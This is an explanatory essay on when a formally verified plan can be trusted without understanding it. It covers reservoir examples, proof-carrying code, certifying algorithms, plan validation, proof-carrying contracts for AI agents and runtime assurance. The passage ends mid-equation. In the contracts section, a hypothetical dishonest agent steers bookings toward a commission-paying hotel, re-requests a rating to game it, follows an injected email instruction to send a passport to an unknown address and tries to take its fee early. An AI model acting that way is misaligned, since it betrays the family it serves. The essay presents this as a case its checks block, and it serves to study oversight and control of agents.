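# When is a verified guarantee enough to delegate a decision without understanding it?

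## Accepting a plan on proof and accepting it on understanding

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves, in a form a machine can check, that a program or design meets stated requirements. The two are combined when an AI system proposes a plan and attaches a proof that the plan respects every limit people have set. The plan may be too long or intricate for anyone to follow, in which case the person deciding whether to carry it out has the proof but doesn't know why the plan takes the steps it does.

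AI systems now act as well as advise, so whether proof alone justifies going ahead with a plan has become a practical question. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, gives as examples a travel assistant that books a flight, a business agent that approves an invoice and a software agent that deploys code. Gabbay proposes trusting such actions on the basis of the checkable evidence that comes with them, regardless of their source.

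### The terms

A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, that someone proposes to carry out. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) defines the planner's problem as finding moves that lead from a start state to a goal state, or proving that no such moves exist. The definition also requires an explicit program that returns the next state for any state and move. This program is a simple *world model*, a formal description of what each action does.

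A *constraint* is a condition that must hold during or after the plan, such as a spending limit or a minimum distance between two vehicles. The *specification* is the full set of constraints and goals, written in a formal language that a machine can check. A *checker* is the program that accepts or rejects a proof that a plan meets its specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses "verifier" for both the checker and whatever produces the proof.

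The proof, or other evidence supplied with the plan, is the *certificate*. A checker can test it without trusting whoever made it. In Gabbay's example, a table records powers of whole numbers, and each column must point to the column for the step before it. A table with a single column, for 2² = 4, is true but fails the check because the evidence for it, a column for 2¹ = 2, is missing. Gabbay describes the scheme as related to proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

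A successful check yields a *verified guarantee* that the plan meets the specification if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues include this condition in their definition, in which the proof always holds relative to a world model. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, including the checker, the hardware it runs on, the specification and the world model.

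The *rationale* of a plan is the set of reasons why it contains these steps rather than others. Polyak and Tate's *Rationale in Planning* (1998) describes it, in a phrase taken from the planning researcher David Wilkins, as "why the plan is the way it is". A person *understands* a plan when they grasp its rationale well enough to say what would change if circumstances changed.

### A reservoir over three days

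A reservoir holds 60 units of water. Its operators require the level to stay between 20 and 100, and they assume that between 5 and 15 units flow in each day. An AI system proposes to release 10 units on day one, 25 on day two and 5 on day three. Since nobody knows the exact inflow, the check tracks the lowest and highest possible levels. Each day it adds 5 to the lowest and 15 to the highest, and subtracts the release from both.

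| Day | Release | Lowest possible level | Highest possible level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 + 5 − 10 = 55 | 60 + 15 − 10 = 65 |
| 2 | 25 | 55 + 5 − 25 = 35 | 65 + 15 − 25 = 55 |
| 3 | 5 | 35 + 5 − 5 = 35 | 55 + 15 − 5 = 65 |

Every level in the table lies between 20 and 100, so the plan passes. The specification is the pair of limits. The world model is the starting level, the inflow range and the rule that the new level equals the old level plus inflow minus release. The six sums are the certificate, and the checker only has to redo them. The trusted base includes the gauge that read 60 on the first morning.

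Six sums cover every possible sequence of inflows within the assumed range, which no number of trial runs could do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same approach for things that are hard to predict, such as human behaviour. The world model allows a set of possible behaviours, and the proof must hold for every one of them.

This proof is short enough for anyone to follow, and a reader who follows every line of it still will not learn why day two releases 25. A little algebra makes the reason plain. Let *R* be the total released by the end of day *t*. The level then lies between 60 + 5*t* − *R* and 60 + 15*t* − *R*, so both limits hold whenever

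15*t* − 40 ≤ *R* ≤ 5*t* + 40.

In other words, the operators may release up to 45 units on day one and up to 50 over the first two days, and the three-day total must be between 5 and 55. The proposed plan has running totals of 10, 35 and 40. Releasing 10 units every day also passes, as does the proposed plan with days one and two swapped. The certificate is the same whether the 25 units released on day two make room for a storm on day four, fill an irrigation order, generate electricity when the price is high, or merely result from the order in which the planner searched.

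Putting the certificate into plain English does not close this gap. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) argue that certificates are opaque to the auditors and compliance officers who must act on them. They count an explanation as faithful if a reader could rebuild the certificate from it alone. One neural network writes the explanation, another rebuilds the certificate from it, and a program compares the two certificates. On 420 certificates from financial compliance, the system scored 90 percent for soundness, a measure of whether the rebuilt version added facts. This is useful to an auditor who cannot read the formal notation. But the reservoir's operators would learn from a perfectly faithful explanation that the level after day two lies between 35 and 55. They would not learn the purpose of the 25, because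 the certificate does not contain it.

### Two ways for the verified plan to go wrong

Suppose the 25 units released on day two raise the river below the dam and flood a footpath along its bank. The reservoir behaves exactly as the proof requires, but nobody wrote a constraint about the path, so no check could have caught the problem. This is a *specification gap*, a difference between what people wrote down and what they wanted. Gabbay warns that a certificate shows that an action meets the formal specification but doesn't establish whether that specification is the right one.

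Suppose instead that a storm brings 60 units on day three. The level that morning is between 35 and 55, so by evening it is between 90 and 110, and the reservoir exceeds its limit if day two ended above 45. The proof is valid, but its premise about inflow was false. This difference between the world model and the world is called a *model gap*. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of *n* steps that passes the check will meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If there is a 2 percent chance each day that inflow leaves the assumed range, the three-day plan will meet its specification with probability at least 0.98³, or about 94 percent. This estimate is only as accurate as the 2 percent figure, and it doesn't cover the footpath.

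Robotics has both problems. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, warns that a plan can pass verification while relying on incomplete predicates (formal conditions that leave something out) or stale perception (an outdated picture of the scene). The two problems have different remedies. Runtime assurance, in which a monitor and a trusted backup keep an untrusted controller within safe limits while it runs, could open the gates further as the storm water arrived, but a monitor that watches only the reservoir level would not detect the path.

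### What "I understand the plan" can mean

An operator who says she understands the release plan may mean that she can read its steps, knows why each step is there, or can predict what happens if conditions change. Research on how people work with automated systems draws nearly the same distinctions. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) applies a scheme from Mica Endsley's work on situation awareness to self-driving cars. Under this scheme, the user should know what the car decided, why, and what it will decide in the next similar state. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) reduces the scheme to three questions, "What?", "Why?" and "What if?".

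Reading the steps is the least demanding of these, but it is more useful than it seems. An operator who knows the valley may see "day two: 25" and immediately think of the footpath, even if she has no idea what the 25 is for. This takes local knowledge and a plan short enough to read, so she could not do it with ten thousand gate settings across forty dams.

To know why each step is in a plan, a person needs a record of the reasons or someone who can work them out. Polyak and Tate describe planners that record these reasons as causal links. Each link names a step, a condition that the step brings about, and a later step that needs the condition. If the 25 is there for a storm, the link would run from the day-two release, through "at least 45 units of free space", to the storing of storm water. Someone who is told this link may still not understand it. The philosopher Alison Hills, whose view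 appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), points out that a person can accept a "because" claim on another's word with only a dim sense of how its two halves connect. For Hills, understanding also requires the ability to draw new inferences from the connection.

That ability leads to prediction. Stephen Grimm, another philosopher the encyclopedia entry discusses, holds that to grasp a structure is to anticipate how changing one part will, or will not, change the others. Mechanics who understand engines can make sense of one they have never seen. With a plan, the operator has two things to predict. The first is what the reservoir will do, and the operator can find this out by rerunning the check with new figures, without knowing the plan's rationale. The check shows that the plan can absorb a day-three inflow of up to 50 units from any level the model allows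 that morning. The second is how the plan should change when circumstances do. The check helps little with this, because so many different plans pass it.

Understanding a plan helps when something changes partway through. If the operators know that the 25 makes room for a storm and the forecast then clears, they can keep the water. The guarantee would still hold for the original plan, so they couldn't tell from it that the plan's purpose was gone. Polyak and Tate give a similar example of a robot that has to push two boxes together and finds a door locked. The planner had recorded which decision led to which steps, in a structure that its inventor, Philip Hayes, called a decision graph. It can therefore trace the blocked step to the choice of route, discard the three steps and two decisions that depend on that choice, and keep the rest of the plan.

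The same operators could also be confident and wrong. Suppose the planner chose 25 because electricity prices peak on day two, but the operators see clouds and conclude that it is preparing for rain. Their explanation fits everything they can see, but it leads them to believe that the system accounts for the weather. Its world model includes no forecast, and they relax just before the 60 units arrive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* calls this "subjective understanding", a grasp of how ideas fit together, whether or not those ideas are true. The person who has it may find it hard to tell from real understanding. Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter achieves lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle,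 but are quite wrong. Even a correct grasp of the rationale can rest on the same mistaken assumptions as the plan. The engineers who chose the range of 5 to 15 could explain every release accurately and be just as surprised by the storm.

### Reason to believe and the right to approve

*Warrant* is good enough reason to believe that a plan is acceptable. Authority to approve the plan is the right to decide that it goes ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) makes a related distinction between theoretical authorities, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, whose judgments are reasons to believe something, and practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. A hydrologist at a nearby university may have excellent warrant for the release plan but no right to open a gate, while the duty manager has that right but may sometimes have very little warrant.

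A checker can supply only warrant, not authority. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that competence alone does not confer a right to exercise power over others. Power must also serve justified ends, follow proper procedures and rest with people whom the community has authorised. Lazar allows exceptions for decisions that belong entirely to the person who makes them, and for cases where the moral stakes are high enough to override the lack of authority. A company scheduling robots in its own warehouse may come close to the first exception, but one operating a dam above an inhabited valley does not. Questions of authority also apply to the specification, since somebody chose the limits of 20 and 100. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a safety specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation.

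One argument for requiring understanding is that people who understand a plan catch errors that a checker misses, which experiments can test. Another is that the people downstream are owed reasons, an obligation that even a perfect record of safe releases would not meet.

### Where the positions divide

Some hold that if the trusted base is sound, a verified guarantee is enough and nobody needs to understand the plan before it goes ahead. Others hold that someone answerable for the decision must understand the plan, however good the proof. A third view is that the answer depends on the decision, so a guarantee may be enough for one plan but not for another.

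They disagree about whether the proof covers what people actually want, which is the problem in both the footpath and storm cases. They disagree about whether the checker can be trusted, since anyone can redo six sums by hand, but people have to rely on software and hardware to check a proof with millions of steps. They also disagree about whether understanding a plan helps people notice that it is bad, such as whether an operator who knew exactly why day two releases 25 would have thought of the footpath or doubted the inflow range before the gates opened.

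## Checking a plan before it runs

Programmers attached machine-checkable proofs to ordinary software decades before anyone proposed doing so for the actions of AI agents. A program is a plan, and a person who runs a stranger's program is in much the same position as the reservoir's operators.

### Proof-carrying code

The kernel, the central part of an operating system, can read and write all of a computer's memory. Some applications work faster if the kernel runs a small piece of their code. A packet filter, for instance, checks whether the application should receive each message that arrives from the network. A faulty or malicious filter could overwrite the kernel's data. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that whoever supplies the filter should also supply a proof that it is safe. They called the combination *proof-carrying code*.

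The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy. The policy for packet filters lets the code read the packet and a small scratch area of memory, and write only to the scratch area. It forbids backward jumps, which rules out endless loops. It also lists what the supplier may assume, such as that every packet is at least 64 bytes long.

Next, a program goes through the filter's instructions from last to first and builds one logical statement, the *verification condition*. Each memory read adds the requirement that its address is readable, each write adds the requirement that its address is writable, and each branch adds a requirement for each path the code can take. If the finished statement is true, the code cannot break the policy. In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the supplier and the recipient both do this, the supplier to learn what to prove and the recipient to know what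 the proof should establish.

In one example from 1996, the kernel keeps a table that holds a tag word for each user and, eight bytes after it, a data word. The user's code may read both, but may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. A user supplies seven instructions that add one to the data word if the tag is not zero. The code starts with the tag's address, *r*, adds 8 to find the data word, and later subtracts 8 to get back to the tag. The verification condition therefore requires that *r* + 8 and *r* + 8 − 8 are readable, and that *r* + 8 is writable if the word at *r* + 8 − 8 is not zero.

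The policy already grants all of this for *r* and *r* + 8, so the proof only has to establish that *r* + 8 − 8 equals *r*. This step needs its own rule because the processor's 64-bit numbers wrap round to zero when they overflow, and the equation holds only if *r* starts as a valid 64-bit value.

The supplier finds a proof and sends it with the code. The recipient rebuilds the verification condition from the code it receives, and a checker tests whether the proof establishes that condition. If someone altered the code on the way, the condition will very likely have changed too, and the proof will no longer establish it. If the altered code does pass, it is still safe. After one successful check, the kernel can run the code any number of times without checking it again.

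Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and measured them on a 175 MHz workstation.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | File size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup (ARP) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
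| TCP packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds with a theorem prover that Necula and Lee admitted was a toy, and checking one was thousands of times faster. The filters ran about ten times as fast as standard interpreted filters, which check memory accesses as they run. After 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the measured network, the TCP filter had saved as much time as its proof took to check.

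These were tiny programs without loops. A loop needs an *invariant*, a condition that stays true on every pass, and Necula and Lee had to write their invariants by hand. They did this for a 39-instruction checksum routine, whose proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. They warned that proofs can in principle grow exponentially with the length of the program, although none of theirs had.

### What the recipient has to trust

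According to Necula, the recipient has to trust only the safety policy, which must be sound, and the program that checks proofs. The recipient does not have to trust the author of the code, the compiler, the theorem prover or the network that delivered the file. The checker in the packet-filter experiment took up about five pages of C code, so a suspicious recipient could write another. A later design, *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, also requires trust in only two things, a formal definition of safety and a small C program. The program uses no software libraries and is short enough for a person to examine in machine language. A digital signature gives much weaker assurance because it shows only where the code came from, and Necula and Lee point out that people can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

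Most of the human judgement goes into the safety policy. It contains a world model, in this case a simplified description of the processor. Necula and Lee left out the pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts because a complete description would have been extremely complex and probably hard to trust.

Their policy also placed no requirement on a filter's final result, so a filter that threw away every packet would have passed. The kernel's owner can accept this because a useless filter hurts only the application that supplied it. But a safe, useless plan from an AI system usually hurts the people who delegated the decision, so their specification has to cover what the plan should achieve as well as what it must avoid.

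### Why checking can cost less than finding

Many other problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue that programmers should take advantage of this wherever they can, and count more than a hundred algorithms that already do. For each input, a *certifying algorithm* returns an answer and a certificate for that answer. A separate checker then accepts or rejects the input, answer and certificate together.

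Suppose a reservoir has five pumps, A to E, and an engineer must put each on the day shift or the night shift. Some pairs share a power line and cannot run together: A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and E. A certifying program reports that a schedule exists and supplies one, with A, C and E by day and B and D by night. To verify it, the engineer only has to check that the pumps in each of the four pairs are on different shifts.

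Now suppose that E and A also share a line. The answer becomes no, and the certificate is the loop A–B–C–D–E–A. Neighbours on the loop must be on different shifts, so the shifts alternate around it. Since the loop has five pumps, an odd number, A would have to be on both shifts. Without the certificate, the engineer would have to trust the program or try all 32 possible schedules. This is a version of the first example that McConnell and colleagues give, which tests whether a network can be coloured with two colours so that no two linked points match.

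The engineer does not need to know how the program found the loop, or that such a loop exists whenever the answer is no, but she needs to see why the loop proves the answer is no. McConnell and colleagues consider this as important as having a simple checker. Under their approach, people therefore still have to understand the certificate, though not the search that produced it.

With two shifts, finding a schedule is fast as well. With three, checking a proposed schedule still takes one look at each pair, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Whether such a method exists is a form of the P versus NP question, which remains open. It also becomes harder to prove that no schedule exists. With two shifts, an odd loop proves this in every impossible case, but with three, nobody knows a kind of short certificate that covers them all. Fast checking requires a short certificate,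 and some correct answers may not have one.

Mehlhorn and another computer scientist, Stefan Näher, took up the approach after finding a bug in their software library, LEDA. The bug was in a program that tests whether a network can be drawn flat without any lines crossing. The checkers for such programs are simple enough to verify in full. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes work in which researchers proved several of LEDA's checkers correct, which is much easier than proving the same for the algorithms whose results they check.

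### Replaying a plan against a model

Planning researchers check a plan by simulating it in software. They write the world model in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which gives every action *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the action, and *effects*, the facts that it changes. All other facts stay the same.

Suppose a crew has to inspect a turbine at the dam. Water enters the turbine's chamber through an intake, and the crew gets in through a hatch. At the start the intake is open, the chamber is full and the hatch is shut. The goal is an open hatch. The crew can take four actions.

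| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Close intake | Intake open | Intake closed |
| Drain chamber | Intake closed, chamber full | Chamber empty |
| Open hatch | Chamber empty, hatch shut | Hatch open |
| Open intake | Intake closed, hatch shut | Intake open, chamber full |

A planner proposes to close the intake, drain the chamber and then open the hatch. A validator checks this plan step by step, starting from the initial facts. The intake is open, so it can be closed, and the validator changes only that fact. Draining requires a closed intake and a full chamber. Both conditions hold, so the validator records the chamber as empty. Opening the hatch requires an empty chamber and a shut hatch, and both conditions hold again. The final state contains the goal, so the validator accepts the plan. If the planner had put opening the hatch before draining the chamber, the validator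 would have reached that step with the chamber still full and rejected the plan.

Long (2003) defines this test formally. A plan is valid if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal. When actions take time, an executable plan must also maintain any condition that an action needs throughout its duration. Researchers needed such a definition for the third International Planning Competition, whose entrants produced more than 5,000 plans. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, explain that once the competition had a definition of a valid plan, they could build a program, VAL, to check plans against it. As long as the model fixes the effect of every action, VAL can check a plan without a separate proof from the planner.

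A validator can have bugs. To rule them out, Mohammad Abdulaziz and Peter Lammich built a validator and proved it correct in a proof assistant, which is software for writing definitions and proofs that a computer can check. Such a proof shows that the validator's verdicts match a formal definition of a valid plan. Users still have to trust that definition, even when they no longer have to trust the validator's code.

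Replaying a plan doesn't work for some richer models. PDDL+ extends PDDL with events that can occur without anyone choosing them. *Expressive Power of PDDL+* shows how to write any computer program as a series of such events, so that a plan succeeds only if the program eventually stops. No general method can tell which programs stop, so no validator can judge every PDDL+ plan. But if the planner can find a proof that its plan is valid, a checker can still confirm the proof.

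### When no plan exists, or no better one

Replaying a plan cannot show that a problem has no solution. Suppose the pump breaks and the crew can no longer drain the chamber. If the planner then reports that the hatch cannot be opened, the crew needs a way to tell whether that is true or the planner stopped searching too early.

A suitable certificate is a set of states, here all those in which the chamber is full and the hatch is shut. The checker has to confirm that the initial state belongs to the set, that no state in the set satisfies the goal, and that no available action leads out of the set. The last condition holds because opening or closing the intake leaves the chamber full and the hatch shut, and the hatch cannot be opened while the chamber is full. Every plan therefore stays inside the set and never reaches the goal. Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert developed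 certificates for planners along these lines. The set may be enormous even when its description is short. Forty turbines like this one would have 8⁴⁰ states, but "chamber one full, hatch one shut" would still be enough to prove that the first hatch must stay closed.

A valid plan can also be a poor one. The crew could close the intake, open it, close it again, drain the chamber and open the hatch, and a validator would accept all five actions. To prove that three is the minimum, the planner can give every state a number:

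- 0 if the hatch is open
- 1 if the hatch is shut and the chamber is empty
- 2 if the hatch is shut, the chamber is full and the intake is closed
- 3 if the hatch is shut, the chamber is full and the intake is open

The initial state has the number 3, every goal state has 0, and no action lowers the number by more than 1, so any plan must contain at least three actions. The checker checks each of the four actions and doesn't have to compare plans. If actions have different costs, no action may lower the number by more than its cost. Many optimisation methods already produce such a bound alongside their solution. McConnell and colleagues observe that all *primal-dual* algorithms, a large family that works on a solution and a bound together, are certifying.

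This certificate contains more of the plan's rationale than the six sums for the reservoir did. The crew can see from its four numbers that the full chamber blocks the hatch and the open intake blocks the draining, which explains the plan's steps. A certificate for forty turbines might contain millions of numbers. The checker could still process it, but the crew would learn little from reading it.

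### Plans that are programs

VAL checks a list of actions, but a machine runs a program, and a mistake in translating the list into the program could undo the guarantee. *Proof-Carrying Plans*, by Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues, closes this gap by making the plan itself a program, written in Agda. In most programming languages, a function's type might record that it turns one number into another, but in Agda it can record that a plan leads from any state with a full chamber and a shut hatch to a state with the hatch open. The planning problem becomes a type, and a plan solves the problem if it has that type, so Agda's type checker can validate the plan.

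Two rules are enough to check a plan. An empty plan is correct if the starting facts include all the final ones. A plan that begins with an action is correct if the current facts include the action's preconditions and the rest of the plan is correct from the facts that hold after the action takes effect. For the turbine, the type checker would go through the same steps as the replay, but the result would be a formal proof attached to a program that can be compiled and run. Schwaab and colleagues also proved in Agda that their rules are sound.

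Their system is a prototype. Its main example is a robot that stacks three blocks in four moves, and its language cannot express that at least one of two facts holds. The trusted base no longer includes a hand-written translation from plan to program, but it now includes Agda and the compiler.

### One proof for each action of an agent

An AI agent arranging a trip rarely has a complete plan to submit, because its next step depends on the last hotel's reply. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes that the agent prove each action immediately before taking it.

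Their main example is a contract in which a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate. Every hotel it books must be rated at least 7 out of 10 by an AI model, and both sides fix the model and its prompt when they sign. The agency earns 300 euros when the trip is booked and the visa granted. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

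The agent runs inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, which holds the passport and the fee and carries out every booking, payment and message. With each request the agent must submit a proof. The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove, so the agent cannot prove something easier instead. Let *v* be what the agent can see, let C(*s*) mean that state *s* satisfies the contract, and let D(*s*, *s′*) mean that, according to the world model, the requested action can take the system from *s* to *s′* at some point while it runs. For every state *s* of the running contract that looks like *v* and satisfies C, the agent must prove that

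there is some *s′* with D(*s*, *s′*), and C(*s′*) holds for every *s′* with D(*s*, *s′*).

The second half covers every outcome that the model allows, including those halfway through the action. Without the first half, an action that the model did not cover at all would pass, because there would be no *s′* to examine and the second half would be trivially true.

Suppose an agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book another night for at most 300. The total will be between 900 and 1,200 euros, and the agent can prove that every amount in that range is within the budget. If the booking could cost 1,200, the total could reach 2,100, which is over budget, so the agent could not prove that the plan stays within it. Because the system may change while the agent is looking for a proof, the proof must also allow for a stated number of automatic steps that the Airlock may take in the meantime,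 for instance to keep the contract within its limits.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a dishonest agent. It tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, and the Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating, gets a 5, and asks again, but the Airlock returns the same recorded 5. It then books a hotel rated 8 for 900 euros. Later, it follows an instruction in an email and tries to send the passport to an unknown address, but no proof goes through because the address is not the consulate's. It also fails when it tries to claim its fee before the visa arrives. The Airlock never detects the commission or the fraudulent email, because it checks only whether each action keeps to the contract.

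### What the theorems guarantee

The central theorem is that the contract's constraints hold at every moment until the contract closes, for any agent, including a hostile one. This follows because the constraints hold when the contract starts, and every accepted action provably preserves them, as do the Airlock's own steps. An agent can send whatever requests and proofs it likes, but a sound checker will not accept a proof of a false statement. Further results show that the agency gets its fee only if the goal held when payment began, and that payment or refund begins by the deadline. Ciliberto and colleagues also provide a version of the theory in Lean, a proof assistant, so that a computer can check the proofs.

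The guarantee rests on seven assumptions. For the travel contract they amount to the following.

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker never accepts a proof of a false statement. |
| Coverage | The model of each tool includes everything that can happen while the tool runs, such as an extra fee. |
| Start and control | The contract starts only when its constraints hold, and the Airlock's automatic steps keep them. |
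| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs the same request whose proof it checked. |
| Fidelity | The records stay true of the world, so that recorded spending covers what the hotels really charge. |
| Adequacy | If the records satisfy the contract, the family has the protection it wanted. |
| Isolation | The agent has no way to act except through the Airlock. |

Sound checking, coverage, start and control, and execution integrity are enough to keep the Airlock's *records* within the limits. Fidelity and adequacy extend the guarantee to the family's money and passport. Isolation makes the guarantee hold regardless of which agent does the work. If the agent could delete emails while a tool was reading them, for example, the models would have to cover everything the agent might do.

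The seven assumptions require hotels, banks and computers to work as expected, but they don't require the agent to behave well, which helps a family that cannot inspect the agency's software. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that before signing, the parties go through what each assumption depends on and either prove it, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk that it fails, or agree to accept that risk. For example, a payment company might take responsibility for its charging limits. The rating is different because the parties agree to treat the AI model's verdict as the truth. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a hotel could write its description to win a good rating without being a good hotel.

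Even if all seven assumptions hold, the family may be unhappy with the trip. The agent could spend 1,900 euros on the first night. The Airlock would accept the booking because it is within the budget, but too little would be left for the other two nights. The family would get back the 300-euro fee but not the 1,900. Each proof covers one action, and none shows that the trip can still be completed. If the Belvedere had scored 7, the agent could also have booked it for the commission, ahead of a better hotel at the same price. Both are specification gaps, and the family would have to add a constraint to close either one.

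The other uncertainty is whether agents can find proofs efficiently enough to be useful. An action without an accepted proof does not run, so an agent that is poor at finding proofs is safe but useless, like the filter that discards every packet. Ciliberto and colleagues expect reusable modules for common services to turn many proofs into routine arithmetic, and AI theorem provers to handle the harder ones. They propose testing this by measuring how long proofs take to find and check, how many requests expire before that is done, and how much useful work gets done at what total cost. They also want such tests to count rejected requests along with violations, so that a system cannot score well by refusing everything.

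Other designs from 2026 put a formal check at the same point. Ciliberto and colleagues describe *Type-Checked Compliance* as translating financial rules into Lean and checking an agent's proposed action before any software carries it out. *Alignment Contracts* uses a simpler language for permitted effects, budgets and disclosures, in which a program can always determine whether an event is allowed. The agent therefore does not need to find proofs, but the guarantee covers only events the language can describe. For example, it does not cover what an agent writes in a message it is allowed to send.

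## Keeping an untrusted controller within limits while it runs

The travel agency's AI agent can pause while it looks for a proof that its next booking keeps to the contract, but a car or an aircraft cannot stop in mid-motion to do the same. In an approach called runtime assurance, engineers do most of the proving in advance, for a simple backup controller. A more capable but unverified controller can then run the machine for as long as the backup could still take over safely.

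### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known design, the *Simplex architecture*, in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Sha explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. A checker then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that a person could take the fast program's place.

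Checking a steering command is harder, because often nobody can tell whether it is right. Sha therefore tests only whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command leads to. The system rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and accepts all others.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reviews the designs that followed. In a Simplex design, the *primary controller* performs the task and may be a neural network, other complex software or a human operator. A *monitor* tracks the machine's state, a *backup controller* always has a safe response ready, and a *switching rule* determines which controller's command reaches the machine. The trusted base includes the monitor, the backup, the switching rule, the sensors and the world model, but not the primary controller. Engineers can therefore replace the primary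 controller with a more complex one without repeating the safety proof.

Sha gives the real-world example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. Airlines had relied on those laws for more than 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second controller can handle. For such an arrangement to work, engineers have to verify that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple software, and that the simple software always runs on time and still works under the faults they have planned for.

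### The states from which the backup can recover

Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't yet broken the constraint against hitting the wall, but no controller can now prevent the crash. A monitor that intervened only after a constraint was broken would therefore act too late.

A state is *safe* if the backup, taking control there and keeping it, would never break a constraint. Let A be the set of states that satisfy the constraints, and let φ(*t*; *x*) be the state that the machine reaches *t* seconds after the backup takes over in state *x*. The safe set is then

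S = { *x* : φ(*t*; *x*) is in A for every *t* ≥ 0 }.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the machine is still inside S. The backup will then keep it there. If the backup takes over outside S, then by definition the machine will eventually break a constraint.

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a fixed obstacle, with a backup that brakes at 5 m/s², needs *v*²/2*b* = 400/10 = 40 m to stop, where *v* is speed and *b* is braking deceleration. The monitor checks the distance every half second, and the car covers 10 m between checks, so the backup has to take over when the obstacle is 50 m away. If the monitor measured 49 m and let the car continue, the next check would come at 39 m, a metre too late.

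The car travels 10 m between checks only if it holds its speed, but an untrusted controller might accelerate. At 3 m/s² the car would cover 10.4 m in the half second and reach 21.5 m/s, from which it needs 46.2 m to stop. The backup would then have to take over at about 57 m. To avoid assuming the worst every time, Hobbs and colleagues give an algorithm that calculates the state the requested command would produce and passes the command on only if that state is in S. The algorithm lets the car approach to 50 m at a steady speed but rejects a request to accelerate made at 56 m.

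All these distances depend on the world model. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 67 m to stop. If the backup took over at 50 m, the car would hit the obstacle at 10 m/s, even though the proof was valid for a dry road. Engineers can allow for this by proving safety for a range of braking strengths, as the reservoir's operators did for inflow. The car then has to start braking earlier, even on dry roads.

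For a car approaching a wall, a formula describes S. For an aircraft near mountains, engineers may be unable to calculate S in advance, so the monitor simulates the backup at every check. The simulation has to end in a condition the machine can maintain indefinitely, such as a car being stopped, an aircraft circling or a spacecraft staying in a safe orbit.

With this method, even the backup can be untrusted. Hobbs and colleagues explain that it may be a neural network that proposes recovery paths, provided that each path serves as a certificate that the monitor checks. If a new path fails the check, the machine can still follow the last one that passed.

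A backup controller that eventually brings a system back on course may do so too late. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticises existing methods of designing backups because they set no deadline for recovery and don't try to make the safe region as large as possible. It proposes a method that does both, for systems whose primary controller may be an AI.

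### Limiting a command instead of replacing it

Switching to a backup can be abrupt. A car that intervenes only by braking as hard as it can is unpleasant to ride in, and repeated switching wears out equipment. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler response. It is a number, *h*, that measures how much margin is left. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The rule is that the smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink:

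d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function and α(0) = 0. At the edge the right-hand side is zero, so the margin cannot shrink any further and the machine cannot leave.

To apply the rule, engineers separate what the command does from what would happen anyway. If the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command, the inequality becomes

L*f* *h*(*x*) + L*g* *h*(*x*) *u* + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

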